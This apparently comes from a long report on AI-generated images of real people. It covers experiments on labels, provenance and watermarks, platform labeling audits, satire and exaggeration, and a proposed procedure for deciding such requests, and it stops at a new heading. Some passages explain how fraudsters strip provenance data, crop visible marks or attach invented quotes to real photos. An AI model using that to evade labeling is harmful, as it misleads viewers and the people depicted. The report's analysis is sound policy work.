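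### "AI-generated," "satire" and "not endorsed by"

The labels a provider might use give viewers different information. "AI-generated" describes how the picture was made, "satire" describes its purpose, and "not endorsed by" contradicts the false claim. Experiments with pictures have mostly compared "AI-generated" labels with warnings that the content is misleading or false. The table shows the change in belief compared with no label, in standard deviations.

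| Label | Experiment | Change |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | −0.14 |
| "Manipulated" | Same | −0.27 |
| "False" | Same | −0.23 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 | −0.34 |
| Altered and could mislead | Same | −0.28 |
| "AI-generated" | Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | −0.27 |
| "Misleading" | Same | −0.28 |

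In the American results, labels that hinted at deception tended to reduce belief more than labels that only mentioned AI, although the difference between "False" and "AI-generated" was not statistically significant. Combining the two kinds of information reduced belief the most, but neither made the other more effective. The German results showed no difference between the two kinds of label. One reason may be that the "Misleading" label there came with a sentence that also said AI had made the content, so both groups read much the same thing.

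Participants in the American study said that "AI-generated" explained how a picture was made better than "False" or "Misleading" did. They also said that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, including labels unrelated to truth. Many viewers apparently take "AI-generated" to mean "fake." This helps against fraud but is unfair to honest uses of AI, such as an illustration of a true story.

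The best evidence on "satire" labels is older and concerns political posts, not AI pictures. In 2019 R. Kelly Garrett and Shannon Poulsen published two experiments, with 218 and 610 participants, on flags attached to inaccurate Facebook posts. Each flag marked a post as disputed by fact-checkers, disputed by other users, or published by a self-described source of humor. The humor flag lowered both belief in the post and willingness to share it, especially among people inclined to believe it, while the researchers found no evidence that the other two flags helped. People also resented the humor flag less than the others.

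Garrett suspected that the humor flag worked because it gave people a reason why the claim was untrue, which a "false" label does not. That explanation fits the comedian's Vantle post well, since a viewer who learns that it is satire understands at once why a film star is holding the can, without assuming an endorsement deal. It fits less well when viewers suspect that the actor was paid to take part in the joke.

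Of the three wordings, only "not endorsed by" addresses endorsement directly, but courts have been skeptical of short denials in trademark cases. In 1987, in a dispute between the television channels HBO and Showtime, a federal appeals court in New York cited research suggesting that disclaimers built on a brief "no" or "not" are generally ineffective. The court also put a heavy burden on the advertiser to show that a disclaimer would significantly reduce confusion. A hurried viewer may notice the famous name and the product but miss the word "not".

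A full sentence such as "This actor has no connection with Vantle" would probably mislead fewer viewers than "not endorsed," but this is a guess that still needs testing. As with a "satire" label, the provider can't know whether the wording is true, so only the user, or a platform that has checked, can honestly add it.

### Influence after a warning

The most worrying results come from experiments in which people knew a video was fake but were swayed by it anyway. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made their own videos for *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, so nobody could have seen them before. In two experiments, a fictional local official appeared to admit in a bar to taking a bribe. In a third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some participants first read a warning that the video "has been identified and flagged as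 a deepfake video."

The second experiment had a control much like the one in a confusion survey. The control group watched a version in which noise from a slot machine covered the incriminating words. The table shows how many people in each group thought Carter was guilty and cited something in the video as their reason.

| What participants saw | Thought Carter guilty because of the video | Above the control |
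|---|---|---|
| Deepfake, no warning | 32 of 37 (86%) | 76 points |
| Deepfake, general warning that deepfakes exist | 25 of 40 (63%) | 52 points |
| Deepfake, warning about this video | 16 of 34 (47%) | 37 points |
| Noise over the confession, no warning | 5 of 48 (10%) | |

By this measure, the specific warning removed about half of the video's influence. The groups were small, so the true share could be much higher or lower. But the warning had a similar effect in the third experiment, where it reduced the proportion of participants who believed the influencer's confession from 88% to 56%.

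Many of these people had believed the warning. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the deepfake with a warning said they thought it was fake, yet 28 of those 52 still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. When people explained why they thought a video was fake, they mentioned flaws in the video more often than the warning. Labels may therefore become less convincing as generators improve and leave fewer flaws to confirm them.

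Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge an alternative explanation, that some participants may have treated the deepfake as a clue in a story and answered accordingly. Carter exists only in the experiment, and the video was almost all participants knew about him. People know far more about a real film star and can often check what the star has actually said.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, replicated the basic finding on a larger scale, in two experiments with 1,250 people each. Participants read about a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a witness named a local politician as the driver, while a control group saw no video. A warning that the video was probably a deepfake, and its content therefore probably false, made people less likely to blame the politician, but they still blamed him more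 than the control group did.

This design is closer to an endorsement than the bribery video is, because it shows somebody vouching for a claim about something else. In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected doctor or as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. The warning had a larger effect when the witness was introduced as the doctor. That is mildly encouraging for labeling fake celebrity endorsements, which work because people trust or admire the person shown. But each participant saw the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds, and a tag in the corner of a post will get far less attention.

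Labels may do even less when the content persuades by argument. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans written messages about policies. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, according to PsyPost, and a label saying that AI had written them made no difference. Ignoring such a label can be rational, since an argument can be good whoever wrote it. An endorsement is different because its force depends on whether the person really gave it, so a viewer who fully accepts that the actor never recommended Vantle no longer has that reason to be impressed.

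A picture can still leave viewers with a feeling about its subject even if a label keeps them from believing it. PsyPost also reported on experiments in which fact-checks made people less likely to believe deepfakes of politicians but did not repair the politicians' reputations, although the bad impression had mostly faded by the end of the week. Similarly, a pleasant picture of a star with a drink might leave viewers with a vague liking for the brand, which a confusion survey would not detect.

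Repeated exposure may also make people more likely to believe a fake. In a survey of 8,070 people in eight countries, those who had already come across a deepfake of Kim Kardashian seeming to admit that she manipulated people online for money were more likely to believe its claim. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because people who are easily taken in may also be more likely to have seen the video. But it suggests that a label may help less if viewers have already seen a fake endorsement many times.

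### What labels do to pictures without them

If people get used to seeing labels on AI pictures, they may conclude that a picture without one is real. Psychologists found a similar effect in 2020, when fact-check warnings on some false headlines made headlines without warnings seem more accurate. Labeling could therefore make a fraudster's fake endorsement more convincing if it lacks a label.

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this. After participants had seen at least one label, they rated unlabeled pictures as slightly more authentic, by 0.057 standard deviations, about a fifth of the label's direct effect. The increase was clear for real photographs, where it is welcome. It was smaller and not statistically significant for unlabeled AI pictures, but the study was too small to show whether the increase differs between the two kinds of picture.

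*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,354 people rated true and false news posts with human-made or AI-generated images. Labeling the AI images lowered belief in the false claims that came with them, as intended. But it also made people more likely to believe false claims with human-made images, and less likely to believe true claims with labeled AI images. Many participants seem to have relied on the labels instead of judging the claims themselves.

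The first side effect gives fraudsters an easy way around labels. A fraudster can take a genuine press photograph of the actor holding a glass and add the words "I start every day with Vantle." The photograph needs no AI label, and in a feed full of labelled images, the lack of one would make the invented quotation more believable.

Other studies suggest that labels instead make people more doubtful in general. Spearing and colleagues found that people who had read the warning also trusted the voiceover less, although the warning did not mention it. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist made people less sure of Carter's guilt even when the video was real. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested headlines on 4,976 people in the US and the UK. Labeling a headline as AI-generated reduced its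 perceived accuracy whether it was true or false, and whether a human or an AI had written it. The Debrief reported on a study of science posts on social media in which an AI label could make misinformation more credible and correct information less credible.

These findings conflict less than they first seem to. A general warning gives people a reason to doubt everything, while labels on particular pictures encourage people to compare those pictures with the rest. Platforms mostly label particular pictures, so the German experiment is probably the better guide to what happens in a feed.

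Its figures can be used to estimate roughly what share of fakes a platform must label to lower their average authenticity rating. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered an AI picture's rating by 0.091, and seeing labels raised the rating of unlabeled pictures by 0.019. If a platform labels a share *s* of all fakes, their average rating changes by −0.091*s* + 0.019(1 − *s*), which is negative only if *s* is above about 17%. The smaller and less certain estimate for unlabeled AI pictures alone, 0.011, gives a threshold of about 11%. A platform that labeled a smaller share might do more harm than good, although people would probably read less into a missing label if labels were rare.

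### Whether the label reaches anybody

Most platform labels start with provenance data. A provider that follows the C2PA standard attaches a *manifest* to each picture. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as a set of statements about the file's origin, its edits and whether AI was involved. Software binds the statements to the file and signs them with a digital certificate, so anyone with the right tool can check who signed them and whether the file has changed since. Cameras can sign photographs the same way, and Leica sold the first consumer model that did so in October 2023.

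A manifest is hard to forge, so a valid one is good evidence of where a picture came from. But screenshots, file conversions and most uploads remove it, so viewers can't infer anything from a missing one.

SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, partly makes up for this weakness. It is part of the picture, so it can survive a screenshot, though heavy editing may weaken it. It also carries less information than a manifest, and a platform can use it only if it has access to a matching detector. OpenAI uses both and concedes that no single method is enough.

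Viewers see neither signal, so the platform has to read it and turn it into words. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' written policies, lists nine that say they look for such signals, including Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. Thirteen say they add labels automatically when users fail to disclose AI content, or even when users had no duty to disclose it. Three stress that users cannot remove an AI label, and only one of those three offers an appeal. A photographer whose real picture is labeled as AI by mistake may therefore be unable to get the label removed.

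The most thorough check of what platforms do is *Drowning in AI Slop* (September 2026), in which Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues examined Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts that covered subjects such as elections and public health or contained AI-related keywords, and had experts classify 500 of them. They also made content with ten popular AI tools, confirmed that it carried the standard signals, and uploaded it to all four platforms.

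The platforms labeled 61% of those test uploads, and they often removed the provenance data afterwards, so someone who downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere shares a file without its history. Platforms had labeled only 33% of the posts that experts identified as deepfakes. The median deepfake in that group had 160,000 views.

These figures are poor but better than earlier ones. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite a test, also from 2026, in which the publication Indicator uploaded content from Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's models. YouTube labeled about half of it, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The newer audit found that all four of its platforms now add labels automatically. The numbers may improve further, because European law gave providers until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks if their generators were already on the market.

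Viewers can also miss a label because of where it is placed. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) examined search results on TikTok and Instagram in Germany, Poland and Spain in June 2025. About half of the AI content found on TikTok carried a label, compared with three of the 13 AI posts found on Instagram (23%). Instagram's label often appeared only after a second click in the app and did not appear on its website. TikTok let users disclose AI in a hashtag, which could be hidden until viewers expanded a long description.

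Given the audit results, labels would have less effect in practice than in the experiments. In the invented survey, the label reduced net confusion from 15 points to 8 among people who saw it. If only 61% of viewers saw the label, average net confusion would be about 11 points, and at 33% it would be about 13. By the German estimates, labeling a third of fakes would lower the average fake's perceived authenticity by less than 2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 9 if the platform labeled all of them.

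The shortfall in labeling also helps fraudsters more than comedians. A comedian who uploads a picture straight from ChatGPT leaves the signals in place and has a fair chance of getting a label. A fraudster can strip the signals or use a generator that never adds any, and the resulting advertisement looks more genuine beside the comedian's labeled joke. A visible notice inside the picture survives a screenshot, but a fraudster can crop it out or paint over it. Automatic labels are therefore better at informing people about AI pictures that people share honestly than at stopping false endorsements. To stop those, a platform has to check the advertiser and the claim.

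## Whether exaggeration shows that a picture is a joke

A picture often loses its label and caption when people repost it, but it usually keeps what the generator drew. If viewers could tell from exaggeration that a picture was a joke, providers could rely less on labels. But people use "exaggeration" to mean three different things, and each gives viewers different information.

### Cartoon style, distorted features and absurd events

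A generator could draw a flat cartoon of the actor with the can of Vantle. It could make a photorealistic picture in which the actor's chin is as long as the can. Or it could make a photorealistic picture in which the actor's face is unaltered, but the actor is standing in a flowerpot while a gardener waters them with Vantle.

| Signal | What a viewer can infer | What the viewer still doesn't know |
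|---|---|---|
| Cartoon style | No camera recorded this scene | Whether the claim is true, and whether the actor agreed to it |
| Distorted features | Somebody changed the actor's appearance, probably to comment on the actor | Whether the actor is in on the joke |
| Absurd event, shown photorealistically | The event didn't happen | Who is making the joke, and at whose expense |

A cartoon style is the easiest form of exaggeration to recognize, but it is weak evidence of a joke, since cartoons also illustrate serious news and advertise products. Distortion is a stronger sign of mockery. However, a caricature exaggerates a person's best-known features, so it works only for viewers who know the face, and viewers may mistake a mild one for a bad photograph.

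Of the kinds of exaggeration, an absurd event depends most on what the viewer already knows to show that a picture is a joke. Anyone can tell that the flowerpot scene isn't real. A pope in a puffer jacket is merely unlikely, and Wu and colleagues list a fabricated photograph of Pope Francis wearing one among the pictures that fact-checkers had to debunk.

This explains why a provider might allow the cartoon and refuse the flowerpot, even though the flowerpot is the more obvious joke. Software can check a picture's style without the up-to-date knowledge of the world it would need to judge absurdity. The cartoon is also harder to misuse, because it still looks like a cartoon when cropped. Cropping the flowerpot and the gardener out of the other picture may leave a convincing photograph of a smiling actor beside a can of Vantle.

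None of the three signals proves that anyone is joking. *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) sorts 70 deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election by whether they are realistic and whether they flatter their subject. It classes 78.3% as unrealistic, and more than half of those as flattering. The White House has since shared pictures of Donald Trump as a Jedi and as Superman, which nobody is meant to believe but which aren't satire either.

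The sample came from a database of known incidents, so the true proportions could differ. The line between realistic and unrealistic is also debatable. Wack and colleagues class Andrew Cuomo's advertisement as realistic, although other people could find a former governor washing a skyscraper's windows absurd.

Exaggeration probably has to be extreme to signal a joke. *On the communicative function of exaggeration* reports three experiments with spoken or written claims. People were more likely to think a speaker was trying to be funny when a statement was highly exaggerated than when it was somewhat exaggerated or not exaggerated. The degree of exaggeration made no difference to how funny they found the statement. If pictures work the same way, a comedian could exaggerate much more without making the joke worse, though nobody seems to have tested that.

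### People who take satire literally

In 2019 R. Kelly Garrett, Robert Bond and Shannon Poulsen surveyed more than 800 Americans every two weeks for six months. Each time they picked ten widely shared false political stories and asked respondents whether the claims in them were true. Many of the stories came from satirical sites.

Ohio State University's *Too many people think satirical news is real* gives early results. At least 15% of Republicans confidently believed eight of the 23 claims from the conservative-leaning *Babylon Bee*. Democrats were more often fooled by the nine claims from *The Onion*. Almost one in eight Democrats was certain that Kellyanne Conway, an adviser to Trump, had questioned the value of the rule of law.

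The fuller analysis is less alarming. *Comparing beliefs in falsehoods based on satiric and non-satiric news*, by Poulsen, Bond and Garrett, covers the answers of 480 Democrats and Republicans to all 120 false claims, 48 of which came from satire. On average, 7% of participants called a satirical claim "definitely true," compared with 9% for the other falsehoods. Some of them probably gave that answer to support their party, not because they believed the claim. In a later survey, about 4% gave the same answer to false claims that the researchers had made up. Subtracting that 4%, as a confusion survey subtracts its control group's result, leaves about 3% for satire and 5% for the rest. The most widely believed satirical claim reached about 16%.

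The participants read plain statements without the source, picture or punchline of the original satire. One said that Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had claimed not to speak English to avoid questions about her Green New Deal. The survey therefore measured belief in the claims without their humor or source, and it can't show how many people would misread the original joke. The Vantle picture loses its humor and source in roughly the same way when a stranger reposts it without its caption.

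Belief also rose with the number of likes, comments and shares a story had received on Facebook, and it rose faster for satire. At around 50,000 interactions, people were no longer more skeptical of satirical claims than of other falsehoods. Wide sharing may make people believe a joke, or believable jokes may get shared more, and a provider can't do much about either.

Republicans believed more of the falsehoods overall, but the gap between the parties was smaller for satire. People usually favor claims that help their own side, but they were especially good at rejecting such claims when they came from satire. Poulsen and colleagues suspect that people find jokes about their opponents funnier, and so recognize them as jokes. This may not help people reject fakes that look sincere. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality*, a 2024 experiment with about 200 people, Republicans rated the statements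 in fake videos of Joe Biden as more believable than Democrats or independents did.

Knowing that something is satire doesn't guarantee that people understand it. In *The Irony of Satire*, LaMarre, Landreville and Beam (2009) showed 332 students a three-minute clip of the comedian Stephen Colbert, who played a conservative television pundit, interviewing the left-wing journalist Amy Goodman. More conservative students were more likely to think that Colbert only pretended to be joking and meant what he said about liberals. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny.

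The effect was modest, with political ideology explaining about 6% of the variation in those answers after the researchers accounted for party, viewing habits and demographics. But unfamiliarity with the show can't explain it, because more than half of the students watched regularly. Heather LaMarre told WNYC Studios that conservatives knew the show was satire but thought liberals were its real target. She said the press had widely misreported the study as showing that conservatives missed the satire.

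LaMarre and colleagues blame Colbert's deadpan style. He rarely stepped out of character, so viewers had to decide for themselves what he meant, and they tended to decide that he agreed with them. A photorealistic joke is deadpan too. Someone who sees "Tastes like a signed contract" on the can may understand that it is a joke and still assume that the actor is making it. That person is as wrong about the endorsement as someone who missed the joke.

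### Unlikely events that look real

The best evidence on unlikely events in realistic footage comes from *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025). The July 2022 experiment involved 601 Americans and used fake videos of Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House. In the plausible fake, she said the two parties should come closer together. In the implausible ones, she attacked the Democrats or praised their opponents. All the fakes used the same footage, and participants judged them similar in quality.

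The researchers asked people to write down their thoughts about the video without telling them it might be fake. By the researchers' coding, 69.6% accepted the plausible fake as authentic. The share was much lower for the implausible fakes, but 38.5% of viewers still accepted a video in which a politician contradicted positions held for an entire career.

Of the people who expressed doubts about an implausible fake, 41.8% said it looked artificial or manipulated, compared with 15.6% of those who expressed doubts about the plausible one. The footage was the same, so the strange words probably made people look harder for flaws. An absurd event could therefore help viewers both by being hard to believe and by making them suspicious of the picture. Both effects depend on background knowledge, because a viewer who had never heard of Pelosi would have had no reason to find the speech odd.

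These videos weren't jokes, and praising the other party is much less absurd than standing in a flowerpot. Viewers may also end up unsure instead of fooled. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick showed people a video that BuzzFeed had made to warn about deepfakes, in which a fake Barack Obama insults Trump. According to Good Authority, participants who saw versions without the ending that revealed the trick were no more likely to believe that Obama had said it, but they were much more likely to be uncertain. An actor still has reason to complain if fans are unsure whether an endorsement is real.

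Outside experiments, people often judge a fake by who posted it and whose side it helps. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined comments on a recording supposedly of a private conversation involving Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan. An Israeli news presenter had posted it in March 2024, and fact-checkers later found that AI had made it. Only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. Most people who rejected the post did so because it clashed with their politics. Some accepted the recording but argued that it justified the army's actions.

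### Why spotting AI is a different skill

Much of the research on AI pictures tests whether people can tell them from photographs. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports a web experiment in which 165 people completed 233 rounds of 20 pictures each. They were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. Accuracy on individual pictures ranged from 26% to 87%. People took about seven seconds per picture on average, and quick answers were close to random, which suggests that people scrolling through a feed would also do poorly.

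*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) reports nearly the opposite result. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 people tried to tell real portrait photographs from portraits made by ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3. They were right 85.2% of the time.

The choice of pictures probably explains most of the gap. Pavão ran each request through Midjourney several times and kept only the most realistic results, while the larger study used different generators and a different set of photographs. Pavão's method is closer to what a fraudster would do, since a fraudster would also discard pictures with obvious errors, such as a hand with six fingers. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) also cites research in which people did much worse on pictures from more advanced generators, so the 85% may already be out of date.

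Confidence isn't a reliable sign of accuracy either. In the study with 1,664 people, those who trusted their judgment more were more accurate. But Mitrevska describes earlier research in which people judged AI-generated white faces to be human more often than real white faces, and those who made the most mistakes were the most confident.

Recognizing an AI picture is a different task from recognizing a joke, however good people are at it. Someone with a perfect score on Pavão's test still couldn't tell whether the actor had consented, and perfect provenance data wouldn't help. Someone who can't spot AI pictures at all can still tell that a senator with a vending machine for a body is a joke. Viewers can also miss the joke in a real photograph. If a comedian hired a lookalike and photographed the scene with an ordinary camera, a perfect AI detector would find nothing.

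As generators improve and visual flaws disappear, AI pictures will become harder to spot, but absurd events will still look absurd. If anything, viewers will have to rely more on what a picture shows.

### Whether realistic fakes persuade more than words

If a realistic fake misled people no more than a written lie, a provider would gain less by insisting on cartoons. Some evidence supports this. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger worked with a professional actor to make fake videos of political scandals. People found the videos about as credible as the same false stories told in text or audio. *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, adds that the videos convinced over 40% of a representative sample.

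*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025) tested homemade deepfakes on 443 people and found that they did not consistently work better than text. According to PsyPost, 6% of participants falsely remembered the invented event after reading about it, compared with 14% after a fake video or recording and 25% after a better fake from a paid service. A realistic fake could therefore leave people with a false memory even if they don't believe it more at the time. Utah Valley University's *Study Finds AI-Generated Videos Influence Voters as Effectively as Authentic Political Content* (2026) reported that fake videos changed voters' opinions as much as real ones, and that most viewers didn't recognize them as fake.

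These results apply only loosely to the actor and the can. A fraudster makes the same false claim by typing "This actor drinks Vantle every day" as by publishing the picture. But an advertisement has to attract attention before it can persuade anyone, and the experiments made people look at every version.

### The missing comparison between a cartoon and a photograph

No published experiment appears to have shown the same false claim about a real person to some people as a cartoon and to others as a photorealistic picture, then compared what the two groups believed.

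The closest related evidence concerns how realistic people think a picture is. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images*, Guo, Zhong and Hu (2025) showed 212 Americans 40 headlines with pictures. Half of the headlines were false and had AI-generated pictures. Participants rated each picture from 0 to 10 for realism and surprisingness, then rated how much evidence it gave for the headline, and later said how much they believed the headline.

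For false headlines, each extra point people gave for realism was associated with 0.36 points more belief, and each extra point for evidence with 0.29 points more. How surprising they found the picture made no difference, which should worry anyone who relies on absurd events to signal a joke. But all the pictures imitated photographs and none concerned politics, so the range from ordinary to absurd may have been too narrow to show an effect. The study also relied on each person's own ratings, and a trusting person might give high scores for both realism and belief.

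Two experiments compared styles, but neither involved a false claim about a real person. When researchers showed 492 Americans the same farmer as a photograph, an AI illustration or an AI cartoon, they found no statistically significant difference in how credible the farmer seemed. In an experiment described in MediaCat UK's *Influencer study*, people's attitudes toward the brand were similar whether a sponsored Instagram post came from a human, a realistic virtual influencer or a cartoon-like one. Neither result suggests that a cartoon is a weak advertisement.

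An experiment could settle the question with eight versions of the Vantle picture. The actor would appear as a cartoon or photorealistically, with normal or distorted features, in the kitchen or in the flowerpot, and every version would carry the words "my favorite drink." Each participant would see one version and answer three questions:

- Did this scene really happen?
- Did the actor agree to promote the drink?
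- Is somebody making a joke, and if so, who?

With 130 people per version, 1,040 in all, the researchers could test each signal by comparing 520 people with 520 others, which is about enough to detect a fall in confusion from 24% to 17%. They could show half of each group the name of a well-known satire account above the picture, which would test the effect of the source without requiring more people. Testing whether two signals work better together would take about four times as many people to detect an effect of the same size, because comparing two differences doubles the standard error. The researchers should also repeat the test with other actors and products, in case a particular face or product is unusually convincing.

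The answers to the second question matter most, because cartoon style will almost certainly reduce the number of people who think the scene happened but may not reduce the number who think the actor agreed. If it doesn't, turning a false endorsement into a cartoon won't protect anyone from it.

### What a cartoon can still claim

There is good reason to expect that result, because advertisers can license a drawing of a celebrity as easily as a photograph.

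Cartoons that no one takes for photographs can still spread other false claims. In September 2024, Trump and his supporters repeated a false rumor that immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets, and AI pictures of Trump with cats and ducks circulated widely. Fortune (2024) reported that some of the pictures were cartoonish and silly, but that many people felt they kept the rumor going at a time when bomb threats were forcing schools and government buildings in the town to evacuate. Nobody measured how much the pictures contributed, and speeches also did a lot to spread the rumor.

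An exaggerated picture can also influence people who don't believe it. Trump's supporters made pictures featuring P'Nut, a squirrel famous on Instagram that the authorities had put down. Wack and colleagues point out that the pictures could make voters like Trump a little more even if they didn't think the squirrel had endorsed him.

The usual reply is that satire often has to look real. A mock advertisement needs to resemble an advertisement, as *Hustler*'s page had to resemble the Campari campaign. The comedian's Vantle picture makes fun of glossy photographs of film stars with drinks, so a cartoon version would lose its resemblance to them.

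The objection and the reply are both reasons not to use cartoon style as the test for endorsements. A cartoon style would spoil the comedian's joke and still suggest that the actor had agreed.

A mock endorsement is safer if the absurdity concerns the endorsement itself. For example, the can might read "The person holding this has never tried it." The picture could then stay photorealistic, and the joke would also serve as a denial of the endorsement. A real company might conceivably pay an actor to hold that can, so this version would be worth adding to the experiment.

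## Deciding six cases

No statute or policy gives a provider a complete way to decide whether to make a picture of a real person. The new procedure below combines the legal tests, the providers' rules and the viewer studies, and it relies only on what a provider can see. No court or company has adopted it, and nobody has tried it on a large set of real requests.

### The questions and the choices

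1. Is a real person identifiable? A name is enough, and so is a face, a voice or a familiar costume.
2. Would viewers take the picture as a record of something real? Photorealism makes this more likely, while a distorted face or an impossible event makes it less likely.
3. Does the picture attach the person to a product, candidate or cause? Holding the product or wearing the slogan counts.
4. What does the joke comment on? A joke about the person's conduct, or about celebrity endorsements, needs the face. A joke that only makes a product more appealing does not. The word "satire" in a request counts for nothing.
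5. Would the sign that it is a joke survive cropping and reposting? The reviewer should imagine that a stranger drops the caption, crops the picture to the face and the product, and posts it under another name.
6. Has the person consented to this use, and has the provider checked?

Consent is the last question here because requiring it for every picture would let people forbid satire of themselves. A joke that passes the other questions doesn't need consent, though consent can make a picture acceptable when it fails them. A Hollywood talent agency would make consent the main question. Tubefilter (2026) reported that the agency, objecting to Meta's Muse Image tool in July 2026, said no third party should use anyone's likeness without "clear, documented consent." That is a good standard for endorsements.

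| What the answers show | Choice |
|---|---|
| Nobody is identifiable, or nobody would believe the scene or think the person had agreed to it | Generate |
| A believable invented event or statement, with no endorsement | Generate in a drawn style |
| A realistic picture whose joke is legible in the frame, or whose subject has consented, or that makes no specific false claim | Generate with a visible mark |
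| A believable link to a product, candidate or cause, with no joke in the frame and no consent | Refuse |

Using a drawn style doesn't solve the problem with endorsements, because a cartoon can still imply that the person consented. The visible mark should say "AI-generated" and overlap the person, so that cropping it out spoils the picture.

Under these rules, the comedian gets the Vantle picture if the slogan is on the can. If it isn't, the provider should refuse and explain that it would make the picture if the joke were inside it. An honest comedian can still make the joke after a minute's delay, while a fraudster has little use for a can that mocks its own advertisement. The rule is harder on an advertising agency that wants a private mock-up, because the agency may have to paste the can in without the provider's help.

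Reviewers should agree about Tom Hanks and Andrew Cuomo. The other four cases leave more room for disagreement.

### Taylor Swift as Uncle Sam

The pictures that Donald Trump posted on August 18, 2024 had different origins. Those of young women in "Swifties for Trump" shirts came from a post by the X account @amuse. The post's satire label did not cover the separate picture of Taylor Swift. The Guardian's *How did Donald Trump end up posting Taylor Swift deepfakes?* (2024) adds that the @amuse post carried a watermark naming a sponsor, the John Milton Freedom Foundation, a small Texas nonprofit that hoped to fund right-wing influencers.

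The picture of Swift was first made to support Joe Biden. NBC10 Boston's *The AI-generated Taylor Swift endorsement Trump shared*, an NBC News story, traces it to a Democrat who typed "Taylor Swift as Uncle Sam" into an image generator. He used Photoshop to add the words "Taylor wants you to vote for Joe Biden," and the poster appeared in a Facebook group with 8,000 members in December 2023. On August 17, 2024, a pro-Trump account on X posted a version with Trump's name in place of Biden's, and Trump reposted it the next day. The account did not respond when NBC News asked whether it had made the change.

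Trump later told Fox Business that other people had generated the pictures and complained that AI versions of him were endorsing products too, according to Mediaite's *Fox Confronts Trump Over Posting Taylor Swift AI Fakes*. Swift replied on September 10 in an Instagram post endorsing Kamala Harris. She wrote that the false endorsement had "conjured up my fears around AI" and convinced her to be open about how she would vote. Within a day, more than 400,000 people followed her link to the government's voter registration site, a reach few victims of a false endorsement have.

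The provider whose generator made the picture saw a five-word request that named no candidate, and the picture showed a singer in a costume. The provider should generate that picture with a visible mark. It should refuse if the request names a candidate, because the finished poster would then tie Swift to a campaign with no sign of a joke. The same applies to the Biden version. Swift had endorsed Biden in 2020, but that was not consent for 2024.

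Refusing the costume too would hinder honest users more than it would protect Swift. The picture would suit a joke about her influence on the economy, and someone who wants a fake endorsement can put a political caption on a real photograph instead. A stricter reviewer could still reasonably refuse, because Uncle Sam is best known from a recruiting poster, which makes a political caption more likely, especially before an election.

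Reviewers may also disagree about the finished poster. NPR reported, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), that many AI pictures shared by Trump's supporters did not seem meant to be taken literally and were aimed at people who already liked him. Public Citizen's co-president, quoted by ABC News, warned of "immensely damaging" harm to society from such misinformation. Both could be right about different viewers. A provider still has to refuse the poster, because it can't limit the audience to people who will get the joke. 404 Media's *Swift Could Sue Trump Under State Law for Fake AI Endorsement* suggested that Swift might also have had a claim under Tennessee's ELVIS Act.

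The picture of the fans is easier to allow. It showed invented women and made a claim about Swift's fans rather than Swift herself. Some fans did support Trump, including the woman in the two real photographs, who had worn the shirt to a rally in Wisconsin. The provider should generate the picture with a mark, unless the request adds a headline saying that Swift agrees. The provider could have read the text on the shirts, but it could not have seen the later post, which claimed that Swift's fans were turning to Trump after her Vienna concert was cancelled.

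DFRLab recorded that people began posting AI pictures of Swift as a communist after she endorsed Harris. A picture of Swift in an absurdly large Soviet uniform would associate her with a cause, but it would mock a choice she actually made, and hardly anyone would think she had approved the picture. The provider should generate it.

### What reposting does to a joke

Someone had changed the name on the Uncle Sam picture before it reached Trump's account. The picture had also moved from a small group of sympathetic Democrats to a candidate who would benefit if people believed it.

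The fans' picture became much harder to recognize as a joke without any such edit, because people recognize satire partly by who posts it, and a repost changes who that is. The satire label was still visible in Trump's screenshot, but readers of the original could also see that it came from an account whose profile included the words "a Dash of Satire," while Trump's followers saw a candidate accepting support.

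Explaining the joke afterward did little to fix this. The @amuse account posted explanations on August 19 and September 11, but Swift had already replied before the second one. Deleting a post doesn't always stop it from spreading, either. In October 2025, Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York released "Criminals for Zohran Mamdani," an AI-made advertisement about Cuomo's main opponent. The campaign quickly deleted it, but people kept sharing copies, according to PoliticsNY's *Cuomo faces backlash after campaign releases, then deletes, AI-generated* (2025).

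A provider can partly automate the question about reposting. Its software could crop the finished picture to the face and the nearest product or slogan, then ask an image-reading model whether the joke is still there. The Vantle can with the slogan would probably pass, but the crop would remove a gardener with a watering can at the edge of the frame. The check would not have caught the Uncle Sam poster, because its creator added the words after generating the picture.

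### Tom Hanks and the dental plan

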